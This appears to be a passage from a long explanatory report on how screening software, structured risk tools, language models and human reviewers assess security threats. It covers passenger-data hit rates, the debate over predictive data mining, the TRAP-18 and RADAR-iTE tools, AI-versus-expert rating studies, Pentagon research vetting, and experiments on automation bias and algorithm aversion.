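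These rates look much better than the EU's, but some of the difference may come from how officials count. One passenger can trigger several hits, and Germany now groups them into a single case. For 2023, *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* reported 383,778 separate hits and 68,856 cases passed on. Dividing the second figure by the first would imply a rejection rate of 82 per cent, which could make it look as if the software improved sharply the next year.

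### Passed on is not the same as dangerous

The cases that survived review were not necessarily threats either. When a German reviewer confirms a database match, it usually means that the passenger or document is the one in the database. In 2025, 76,204 of the referrals came from alerts for property, a category that includes travel documents, and the government has no figures on what officers did about them. Officers confirmed the identity of 12,819 passengers after alerts for people. The largest group, 5,408, were people whom the police wanted to check openly. The police wanted only to locate another 2,848. The members of parliament who asked for the 2023 figures noted that the people sought can include witnesses and possible victims.

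Officers acted on arrest notices in 1,556 cases, 0.6 per cent of everything the software flagged. That figure is not limited to violent people, because the directive also covers drug trafficking and other serious crime. The government has no finer breakdown, so the share of flags that correctly identified terrorists is unknown.

The figures also provide little evidence about prediction. Patterns produced under 2 per cent of Germany's cases in 2025, and nearly all the rest involved matching. The government did not report how many of the pattern-based cases remained after review.

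### Why prediction is harder than matching

*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) is the classic case against predicting terrorism from data. Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, wrote it with Jim Harper, who studied information policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They objected to software that starts with no suspect and looks for people who fit a statistical pattern, but not to searching records for the associates of a known suspect. Two of the September 11 hijackers were on a government watch list before the attack, and several of the plotters shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent flyer account, so investigators who followed those links might have found others.

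Their main reason was a shortage of examples. Retailers build their models from millions of purchases, and banks learn from many thousands of frauds a year. Major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years, and the planning differed each time. Someone who plots alone after a personal grievance leaves different traces from a group that trains abroad and sends money across borders. A model trained on one may miss the other. Searching for anything unusual does not solve the problem, because nearly everyone is unusual in some way and a careful attacker can behave normally.

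The shortage also makes it hard to test a detection rate. To be 95 per cent confident that a system catches at least 99 per cent of attackers, testers would need about 300 past attackers whose records its developers had not used, and the system would have to flag all of them. With 20 attackers, a perfect result would show only that the rate was probably above 86 per cent. The false positive rate is much easier to estimate, since almost everyone in any large sample of travellers is harmless. An agency may therefore know fairly well how many innocent people its software flags but have little idea how many attackers it would catch.

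Smith and colleagues could test matching software on hundreds of thousands of pairs of records because analysts had already established which ones belonged to the same person. No comparable file exists of people who would have carried out an attack, because a refused passenger's record looks the same whether the passenger was harmless or the refusal stopped an attack. Software trained on past listings and refusals will mainly learn whom officials suspected. A stronger model can't recover outcomes that nobody observed, though it can make better use of the evidence in a file.

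Jonas and Harper's example of failure is more ambiguous than they allowed. In the days after September 11, Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, searched its records for people with traits he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion. His final list had 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper called this a false positive rate of over 99 per cent, by which they meant the share of alerts that were wrong. The list had a precision of 0.4 per cent and missed 14 of the 19 hijackers. But in a population of 300 million, a person on it was about 65,000 times as likely as the average person to be a hijacker. That would be remarkable for a prediction, but Asher built the list when the attackers and their methods were already known.

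### When a weak filter is worth having

Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy centre, answered Jonas and Harper at a Senate hearing a month later. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepted that a single search for a very rare kind of person would produce mostly false positives, but said that nobody had to act on one search alone. A filter is useful if it gives "lift", meaning that threats are more common among the people it selects than in the whole population. Officials can then check that smaller group with a slower, more accurate method, and trace the contacts of any real threats they find to identify some that the filter missed.

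Suppose that, in the invented example, human reviewers check the 10,099 alerts as a second stage. They correctly clear 99 per cent of the harmless people and keep 95 per cent of the threats. About 94 threats and 100 harmless people would remain, so precision would rise from 1 per cent to almost half. The reviewers would also miss about five threats, in addition to the one that the software missed.

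A second check works only if it brings in new information. For a doubtful name match, reviewers can often find that information in one more record. In 2025, a German unit with 100 filled posts rejected 146,636 cases before border officers had to deal with them. Checking a prediction about intent may require an interview, surveillance or a search of someone's messages.

Attacks are too rare to provide many examples, so Taipale also suggested training separate models on identity theft, weapons purchases and suspicious money transfers, which are more common, and combining the results. This would supply more data, but most people who commit identity theft are not planning an attack. Combining the models helps only to the extent that harmless people and ordinary criminals seldom show several of these signs together. Taipale cited early research in which a multi-stage design greatly reduced false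 positives, but he acknowledged that each stage further reduces privacy and that real systems needed more study. Harper (2007), in written answers for the same hearing, objected that secrecy made it hard to tell which programmes mined data at all, let alone whether they worked.

The two sides were closer than their language suggests. Taipale thought that a pattern match should lead only to further investigation and should never automatically cause serious harm. He also pointed out that Jonas himself had written earlier in 2006 that data mining could help officials decide which of several hundred thousand people with expired visas to investigate first. There, officials already have grounds to investigate everyone on the list, and the software affects only the order.

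Their remaining disagreement depends largely on what happens to the people the filter selects. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, an article from the digital rights group EDRi, uses the five-in-six figure to criticise the EU system as error-prone. A high rejection rate is not a strong objection by itself if the check takes a minute and the passenger loses nothing, but the same precision is much harder to defend if each alert leads to an interview. If all 10,000 harmless travellers in the example waited forty minutes, as Yekaterina Orlova did, they would together lose about 67 hours for every threat detected, not counting missed connections. Reviewers may also grow less careful when almost every alert is false.

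False alerts probably burden some travellers more than others. A rule about one-way tickets and certain regions will keep selecting people whose work or family takes them there, whereas a random error would seldom affect the same traveller twice. The people selected may have no way to find out why. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that neither the EU directive nor most national laws expressly required authorities to tell people about a verified match. The European Commission considers a false positive a greater interference with a person's rights than the storage of their data, because the unit's staff never see stored records that raise no alert.

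A filter also has to find people whom officials would otherwise have missed. The Commission described a passenger whose travel fitted a pattern for visits to a terrorist training camp, and who was later confirmed to belong to a violent extremist group. Name matching cannot find people this way. But the EDPB objected that the Commission had given too little detail about its thirteen case studies to show that the whole system was necessary. In one of them, the software flagged a convicted drug offender on the run, whom an ordinary passport check at the border would have caught.

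## Which parts of an assessment depend on context, and how well do people judge them?

After filters reduce millions of travellers or thousands of tips to a smaller group, someone has to work out what the facts about each person mean. Yekaterina Orlova's last-minute ticket looked suspicious until an officer asked why she had bought it, and such context is often missing from the file.

### Facts that can mean two things

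Five judgements of this kind come up repeatedly. The examples in the table are invented.

| Judgement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a threatening message meant? | A pupil posts "nobody will be laughing on Friday" | What the pupil's friends took it to mean, and whether the pupil can get a gun |
| Is an association innocent? | An applicant for a security clearance phones a suspected spy every week | The suspect teaches her son the piano |
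| Is the source reliable? | A caller reports his neighbour as a terrorist | The two are in court over a fence |
| Do circumstances clear the person? | A man buys half a tonne of fertiliser | He has farmed the same land for years |
| Has the situation just changed? | An employee with an old grudge stops making threats | Whether he has found a better job or begun to prepare an attack |

A teacher, an employer or a relative could often supply the deciding fact in one conversation. Without it, even experienced officials have to guess, and their guesses differ. In *Assessing Shooting Threats Is a Matter of Life or Death*, Riedman, Peterson and Densley (2021) asked 229 American law enforcement officials to rate invented school threats from 1 to 10. In one scenario, a teacher finds a pupil's stick-figure drawing of a school shooting in a bin. Sixty-two per cent rated it between 1 and 3, but 27 officials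 rated it 8 or more.

The article compares this scenario with a drawing that a teacher found at Oxford High School in Michigan before the shooting there in November 2021. But the Oxford drawing included the words "The thoughts won't stop help me", which the scenario lacked. American schools receive roughly 100,000 threats a year, and very few end in a shooting, so a low rating for the stick figures may have been sensible. The survey shows that officials disagree, but not which of them were right. According to K-12 Dive, in a later study of school-shooting threats that Riedman co-wrote, it was hard to tell a real threat from a joke in 40 per cent of cases.

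Having more of a person's words does not always produce agreement. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Law Officer's *Canadian School Shooter Used ChatGPT To Discuss Gun Violence* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes several days of messages to ChatGPT about gun violence. Employees of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot, had urged the company to tell the police. It did not do so, according to Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

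### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have argued for seventy years about whether an expert or a formula makes better use of the facts in a file. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies of forecasts about outcomes such as academic results and parole violations. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* reports that statistical methods consistently beat skilled professionals, and that many clinicians reacted with hostility.

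Later reviews were much larger. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) drew on 136 studies and found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the two were closer or the experts did better. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable where it costs less, and it gives the same answer to the same facts every time.

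These studies compared ways of combining facts, which is only part of an assessor's work. People are good at collecting information but less good at weighing many pieces of it together. An interviewer may therefore be the best person to find out that a suspect has lost his job, but a poor judge of how much that should add to the suspect's risk.

Meehl allowed for a "broken leg" exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, someone who learns that he broke his leg this morning is right to ignore the formula. The exception works because the fact is certain, its effect is obvious, and it is too rare for the formula to include. Few facts about a suspect meet all three conditions. "He seemed calm when I spoke to him" meets none, but an assessor may find it just as persuasive. Many prison and probation services allow staff to override a risk score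 for such reasons, a power that *Betting Against the Odds* calls important but largely understudied.

The finding that formulas outperform experts also does not fully apply to terrorism, because there have been too few attacks to set the weights in a formula. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) lists further objections from scholars. One, which Sageman also raises, is that researchers seldom compare attackers with similar but harmless people. Another is that the signs that someone will adopt extreme views may differ from the signs that they will attack. Newer research cited in the review weakens some of these objections. It found that similar factors predicted both extreme attitudes and extremist violence, and that several risk factors together predicted attacks better than fewer did. These findings make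 a formula more plausible in principle, but researchers would still need attacks to test it on.

### Rating a person on 18 items

Most assessors of violent extremism compromise by using structured professional judgement, with a fixed list of factors but no formula. One widely used example is the TRAP-18, or Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, by the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy. Eight of its items are "proximal warning behaviours", which tend to appear close to an attack. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, set out the definitions:

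| Warning behaviour | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause that damages work or relationships |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, an heir to earlier attackers or the agent of a cause |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, apart from the planned attack, to test one's own ability |
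| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity connected with the target |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intention to attack |
| Last resort | A belief that there is no choice left but to act now |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat made to the target or the police |

The other ten items, the "distal characteristics", are longer-standing. They are a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, failure to join an extremist group, dependence on an online community, thwarted career goals, changes in thinking and emotion, failure to form a lasting sexual relationship, mental disorder, unusual creativity, and a history of criminal violence.

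The assessor ideally interviews the person, talks to people who know him and reads his records. She then marks each item as present, absent or unknown. A single warning behaviour means the case needs active management, while distal characteristics alone call for monitoring. She does not add the items into a total score. She finishes by describing how an attack might unfold and what could prevent it.

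Suppose a man has lost his job, blames a minority for it and spends his nights in an extremist forum. He has only distal characteristics, so the police monitor him. If he has told his sister that he will attack a mosque, that is leakage, and his case gets a higher rating. The rating depends on whether anyone asks the sister and whether she is willing to answer.

Files often lack such answers, and the gaps can make a dangerous person look like a lesser concern. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues describe a study that used public sources to rate 77 people involved in attacks or terrorist groups. For 11 of the tool's 18 items, researchers lacked the information for more than half of the people. The European files had more gaps than the American ones, and the tool recommended active monitoring for fewer of the Europeans, although all of them had been involved in terrorism.

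### Do assessors agree, and are they right?

Researchers often measure agreement between assessors with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two experts who rated 22 terrorists in Europe on the TRAP-18 reached an average of 0.90. Two raters who assessed 58 people linked to the American "sovereign citizen" movement reached 0.76. A more recent study that Acklin and colleagues cite used a related measure and found values of only 0.20 to 0.63.

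Agreement may also fall when ordinary staff do the rating. The clearest comparison comes from the ERG22+, a similar tool that British prisons use. Two researchers with long experience of it reached a kappa of 0.93 on 50 cases, but 33 trained practitioners reached only 0.47 on one case and 0.59 on another. Two cases are too few to give a reliable figure for daily work, but they are a reason not to assume that staff will match the researchers who validate a tool.

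The evidence on prediction is weaker still. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found 20 studies, published by the end of 2021, of six tools for assessing extremists. The studies covered 1,106 people in total, and half of the studies had samples that were too small. For the TRAP-18, the pooled correlation between ratings and violence was 0.62, which is high, but the individual results varied widely. In every study the outcome was already known when the assessment took place, so none tested whether assessors could identify people who would later attack. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues advise against using any of these tools as the only basis for an important security decision, though they consider them useful checklists.

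A tool that performs well in a study sample can be much less precise in a population where violence is rarer. *Risk and Threat Assessment Instruments for Violent Extremism* (Clesle, Knäble and Rettenberger, 2024) describes a German study of violent and non-violent Islamists in which researchers counted TRAP-18 items and treated nine or more as high risk. This threshold identified 65 per cent of the violent people and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, and 81 per cent of those flagged were violent. Those figures imply that about a quarter of the sample was violent. If one person in 1,000 were violent, the same error rates would mean that only about 1 per cent of those flagged were violent. The real base rate is probably higher than one in 1,000, because police apply the tool to people who already worry them, but nobody knows what it is.

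Some items seem more informative than others. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, an article that Meloy co-wrote, reports that four warning behaviours (pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort) have separated attackers from non-attackers in several studies. Direct threats are not among them, although threats often bring people to official attention.

### A score that assessors may not override

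Germany's federal police chose a stricter method after Anis Amri drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016 and killed 12 people. Their tool, RADAR-iTE, ranks Islamists already known to the police. DW's *How dangerous are 'dangerous' German Islamists?* describes 73 standard questions with standard answers, based on "observable behavior", not ideology or religious habits. The original version sorted people into three risk levels, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Instrument des Bundeskriminalamtes zur Risikobewertung potentieller islamistischer Gewalttäter*.

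The current version has 59 factors and two levels, high and moderate. In the scoring Clesle and colleagues describe, each risk factor adds 1 point and each protective factor subtracts 1, so someone with 14 risk factors and 5 protective ones scores 9. Anyone above a fixed cutoff is rated high risk. Certain "red flag" factors or combinations lead to a high rating whatever the total, and a combination of protective factors can end the assessment. The designers did not intend assessors to add factors of their own or override the result.

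In one test, 12 raters assessed 10 cases and agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This statistic differs from kappa, so it can't be used to calculate how much more closely the German raters agreed than users of the ERG22+. In a sample of 117 people, the current version had an AUC of 0.78, meaning that a randomly chosen high-risk person would score higher than a randomly chosen moderate-risk person 78 per cent of the time. But the risk levels in that test came from an examination made before the tool existed, so the result shows that the score largely reproduces an earlier classification, not that it predicts attacks.

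Context still affects the score because an officer has to decide whether each factor is present. The red flags cover unusual but decisive facts that the designers thought of in advance. Police also discuss high-risk people in case conferences, where they can consider anything the score left out. The weakness is in cases below the high-risk cutoff. If an officer knows something alarming about a moderate-risk suspect that none of the 59 factors covers, the score will not change, and the next routine assessment may be a year away.

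### Language models with the same file

Several recent studies gave language models and human assessors the same material. Acklin and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o a 2,430-word guide to the TRAP-18, then had it rate a disguised account of a real man with severe paranoid psychosis. The model took under two minutes, while two trained experts took three hours and two and a half hours to rate the same account. All three marked fixation, leakage and a direct threat as present and the other five warning behaviours as absent.

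The model and the lead expert disagreed more about the distal characteristics, but so did the two experts. The man had married four times, which one expert counted as a failure to form a lasting relationship. The other did not, because the man had been married. He also sent emails and posted on social media, which only one expert counted as dependence on an online community. Agreement on these ten items was 0.58 between the experts and 0.62 between the model and the lead expert.

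The model's answers varied from run to run. The team suspected that the negative wording of "failure to affiliate" with a group had confused it, so they changed this to "rejection by". The model then got that item right but changed two other answers, and its agreement with the lead expert fell to 0.48. In five further runs on the same file, it found identification once and last resort once, both among the four behaviours that separate attackers from others. It found leakage and a direct threat in all five, so every run would have led to active management. The team tested a single case and judged answers against the lead author's own rating. Meloy, a co-author, earns income from the tool.

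*Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?* describes a larger comparison from Riedman's doctoral dissertation. Six language models rated six school-threat scenarios that 245 police officers had rated earlier. The models' ratings were within one point of the officers' average and varied less. Riedman suggests that a model could be the sole assessor in schools without trained staff. His results don't support this, because the officers disagreed with one another and matching their average doesn't show that the models were right. The comparison also didn't allow the models or the officers to question the pupil.

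Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, found a larger difference between people and models. Three criminologists and three models (the September 2024 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini) rated ten fictional offenders. All six followed the approach of the HCR-20, a structured tool for assessing general violence, but the models did not receive its manual. The models' ratings averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale, while the criminologists' averaged 2.8. The models also agreed with one another more closely (0.79) than the criminologists did (0.56).

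The difference seems to come from how they weighed old and new facts. In one case, a criminologist pointed to six months of better impulse control, while Claude, given the same file, stressed the offender's recurring history of violence. Farber suggests that models give too much weight to past violence because it is plainly recorded, but also that the criminologists may have been too optimistic about recent progress. The offenders were invented, so there are no later outcomes to show whose judgment was more accurate.

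Outside criminal justice, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, tested how well models assess the risk of suicide, partner violence and substance misuse. They concluded that models can help detect and structure risk under controlled conditions, but need careful supervision and validation before anyone considers using them in clinics.

Language models may still be able to judge context. In two of the studies, they came close to experts when the relevant facts were in the file, and stronger models have appeared since. A newer model may well handle a negative phrase or a report of recent improvement better. It could also list what a file lacks and suggest whom to ask. But it can't use information that nobody has collected, and someone still has to persuade a frightened sister to talk or get a warrant to search a garage.

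Here too, researchers have rarely followed people after an assessment to see what they did. *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026) notes that few studies examine attacks by pupils whom schools had already assessed. Until more researchers do this follow-up, how often a model agrees with experts can't show how accurate it is, because the experts might be wrong.

### The Pentagon's plan to vet researchers

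A 2026 Pentagon plan involves all of these difficulties. The department funds publishable university research that may have military uses, and it wants to know which of the scientists have compromising ties to China or other adversaries. According to Military Times, an inspector general reported in May 2025 that two overseers were not enough to vet 27,000 research awards. If the two had split the awards and checked each one once a year, they would have had about nine minutes per award.

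When asked about hiring more staff, a Pentagon official pointed to software. A January 2026 directive required the department's AI office to identify tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" and ordered a common database of grants. It also called for a year-long assessment of the damage from selected research projects, including some that a US House committee had flagged with the help of AI.

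The committee alleged in September 2025 that the Pentagon subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. University representatives found mistakes in its report. The report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one of them, which had no American authors or federal money. The report also treated a paper on transistors by an author with ties to the Chinese military as Pentagon-funded, but the paper only cited work the American military had funded. The committee declined to comment on the cases.

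Both mistakes treat a link between two names as a particular kind of relationship. A careful reader could correct them from the essay's funding statement or the paper's references, without deep insight into anyone's intentions. A good language model could too, if it had the full text and had to quote the sentence it relied on. Two examples can't show how many of the 1,400 papers the committee got wrong, or whether software or staff made the errors.

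People have made the same mistakes without AI. The China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that began under the first Trump administration, brought 77 cases. About 30 per cent of them involved academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or funding, but often the rules had not required disclosure, or the partner or funding did not exist. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Military Times that investigators had mistaken co-authorship for direct contact and old ties for current ones. Smith warned that software trained on citations and affiliations could repeat those mistakes.

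Gaps in the Pentagon's files may be a bigger obstacle than the quality of its software. Under its rules, writing a paper with a scientist in China is not alone enough reason to refuse a researcher money, so officials have to examine the researcher's outside funding and employers. In the inspector general's sample, about 80 per cent of Air Force funding transactions lacked documents that could reveal such ties. A program could check all 27,000 awards for missing forms overnight, but an official would then have to get each form from the university and ask about anything odd in it.

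Former intelligence officials disagree about how much to automate. Jeffrey Stoff, who spent 18 years as an analyst, would use AI for laborious tasks such as comparing the organisations in disclosure forms with blacklists, and have people check the results. He thinks the department needs more staff who know the language, the culture and the details of the rules, because software cannot identify every harmful tie from records. David Cattler, who led the agency that vets people for security clearances, is more positive about AI. He argues that there are so many researchers and duplicate alerts that automation is needed to direct analysts to important cases, but he too would have analysts judge context and intent.

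Both views are plausible, but the Pentagon has published nothing that would let outsiders test them. It told Military Times that it does not disclose the criteria or weights in its threat assessments, whether people or software make them. Past cases are also a poor guide, because a dropped prosecution does not prove that a scientist was harmless.

### Asking, adding up and predicting

People's clearest advantage is in obtaining facts that are not yet in the file, which is where a good interviewer matters most. The comparisons with language models did not measure this, because both sides received a finished account and neither could ask questions. A person who knows the case is also best placed to notice a true broken leg, meaning a rare fact that justifies overriding the prediction, provided she can name the fact and someone else can check it.

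Rules are better for the steps that follow. Fixed instructions can ensure that every assessor considers the same factors, adds them up in the same way and reopens the case on time. The studies of formulas support using rules most strongly where past outcomes are available to set the weights. In terrorism cases, a rule can make assessments more consistent without making them more accurate. Language models can find evidence for each item in a long file much faster than an expert, and an assessor can check the work if the model quotes the passage behind each rating.

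No one has shown that people or software can predict which of several worrying people will attack, or tell from a short message alone whether it is a joke. There may still be moral reasons to leave such decisions to a person, but people have not yet been shown to predict better than software. Officials can sometimes choose a response that does not depend on predicting correctly. Riedman and colleagues argue that real school-shooting threats tend to be cries for help from pupils in crisis. If so, a conversation and an offer of mental health care would be worthwhile even for many pupils who would never have carried out the threat, while a criminal charge could harm them for life.

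## What do experiments show about how reviewers treat machine outputs?

In the comparisons between experts and language models, each side judged the case alone, but a reviewer usually sees the software's answer before deciding and may trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and ignore it otherwise.

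### The experiments behind the three terms

The best-known demonstration of automation bias used a flight simulator. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students several tasks at once, including watching a set of gauges and responding to certain readings. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and gave them instructions. The gauges were always right, but the computer was occasionally wrong.

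A few times, the computer failed to report something that the gauges showed. Students without a computer responded correctly to 97 per cent of these events, but students with one responded correctly to only 59 per cent. Psychologists call such a miss an error of omission. At other times, the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students made an error of commission by following the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time. An airport officer makes an error of omission by letting through a traveller with a doctored passport because no alert came up, and an error of commission by detaining Yekaterina Orlova over a name match when the same screen shows a different birth date.

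Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated algorithm aversion in 2015. In five experiments, participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, on questions such as how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen the model make mistakes chose it less often than those who had not seen it forecast, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, contrast this with a 2019 study in which laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person.

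The idea of selective adherence comes from a 2023 paper by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. Their Dutch participants played school board members deciding which teacher's contract to end. They saw an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments (605, 904 and 1,345 people), so the expected automation bias did not appear. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no difference whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

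The third experiment used civil servants and did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on risk software, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

Their test for automation bias was also narrower than Skitka's. It compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so it would not detect people who defer too readily to both.

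### Hiring with a fair or a discriminatory AI

A much larger group of working professionals took part in an experiment for the European Commission. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who worked in human resources or banking. In the summer of 2023, each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and played a game about repaying a loan. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

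A third of the professionals decided without help. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told both AI groups which one they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always taking the AI's advice.

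The Commission has summarised these results in two ways that seem to conflict. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that they were "just as likely to follow" an AI whether or not its makers had programmed it for fairness. Both are correct, because the professionals overseeing the two systems gave them equally little weight. But read alone, the 2024 summary could suggest that the AI had no effect, and the 2025 summary that people obeyed a discriminatory AI.

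Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men instead. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. An AI that only weakly influences each choice can therefore still change how a whole group fares, which matters for an agency that makes thousands of such choices a week.

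Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion and overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The evidence for aversion is good, since ignoring the advice cost people money. The evidence that they used the AI selectively is weaker, because their stated preferences influenced their choices just as much when they had no AI. Someone who always picks men will agree more often with an AI that favours men than with a neutral one, even without looking at its grades.

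### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Two related national security experiments involved aircraft instead of people, but the advice resembled a watch-list alert because it gave a yes-or-no identification that participants could accept or reject. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

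Participants practised on five aircraft and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten rounds that followed, they saw only part of the aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. A short description presented the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained.

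Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Participants with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent of the time for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

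The advice was sometimes right, so switching answers was not always a mistake. The better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. Among them, the share of switches that corrected a wrong answer rather than spoiling a right one rose from about half for those with little background in AI to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. However, few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The experiment also did not assign people their AI background, so some other trait may explain part of the pattern.

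Confidence also affected how often participants switched their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. An adviser described as a well-tested human analyst persuaded people most often, but when the adviser was described as still in testing, people were more willing to listen to an AI than to a person. Participants who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to how well tested the AI adviser was.

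In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. This gives some reason to doubt Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this work.

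Cadets also responded more sensibly to the description of the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when told it was well tested as when told it was still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to how often the comparison group switched.

Military training may not be why the cadets did better. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, about the same as guessing, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. The public therefore had good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores makes this explanation less likely, but the groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries instead of one. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove what caused the difference.

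Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. They count 1,592 trials for the public, which is close to the total number of easy rounds in which 702 people would have received AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the participant had nothing to change. They acknowledge a related problem, that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in themselves rather than because they distrust the machine.

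### When equally good models disagree

Lee and colleagues studied real admissions decisions at a selective American university in 2022. Officers read 19,545 applications, each with a model's score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of admission. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, and a random draw determined which score the officer saw. Officers did not know which model had produced the score and never saw the other model's score, so the experiment tested whether the arbitrary choice of model affected applicants, but not how well officers handle uncertainty when a screen displays it.

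Applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often when reviewers saw the higher of the two scores, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.21). The effect also did not grow steadily as the models disagreed by more. Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point rise would have improved their chances by roughly a quarter.

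The result could mean that officers gave the scores little weight, or that they used them but disregarded differences of a point or two. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not show how having a score affects decisions, because every application came with one. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct their attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected an applicant.

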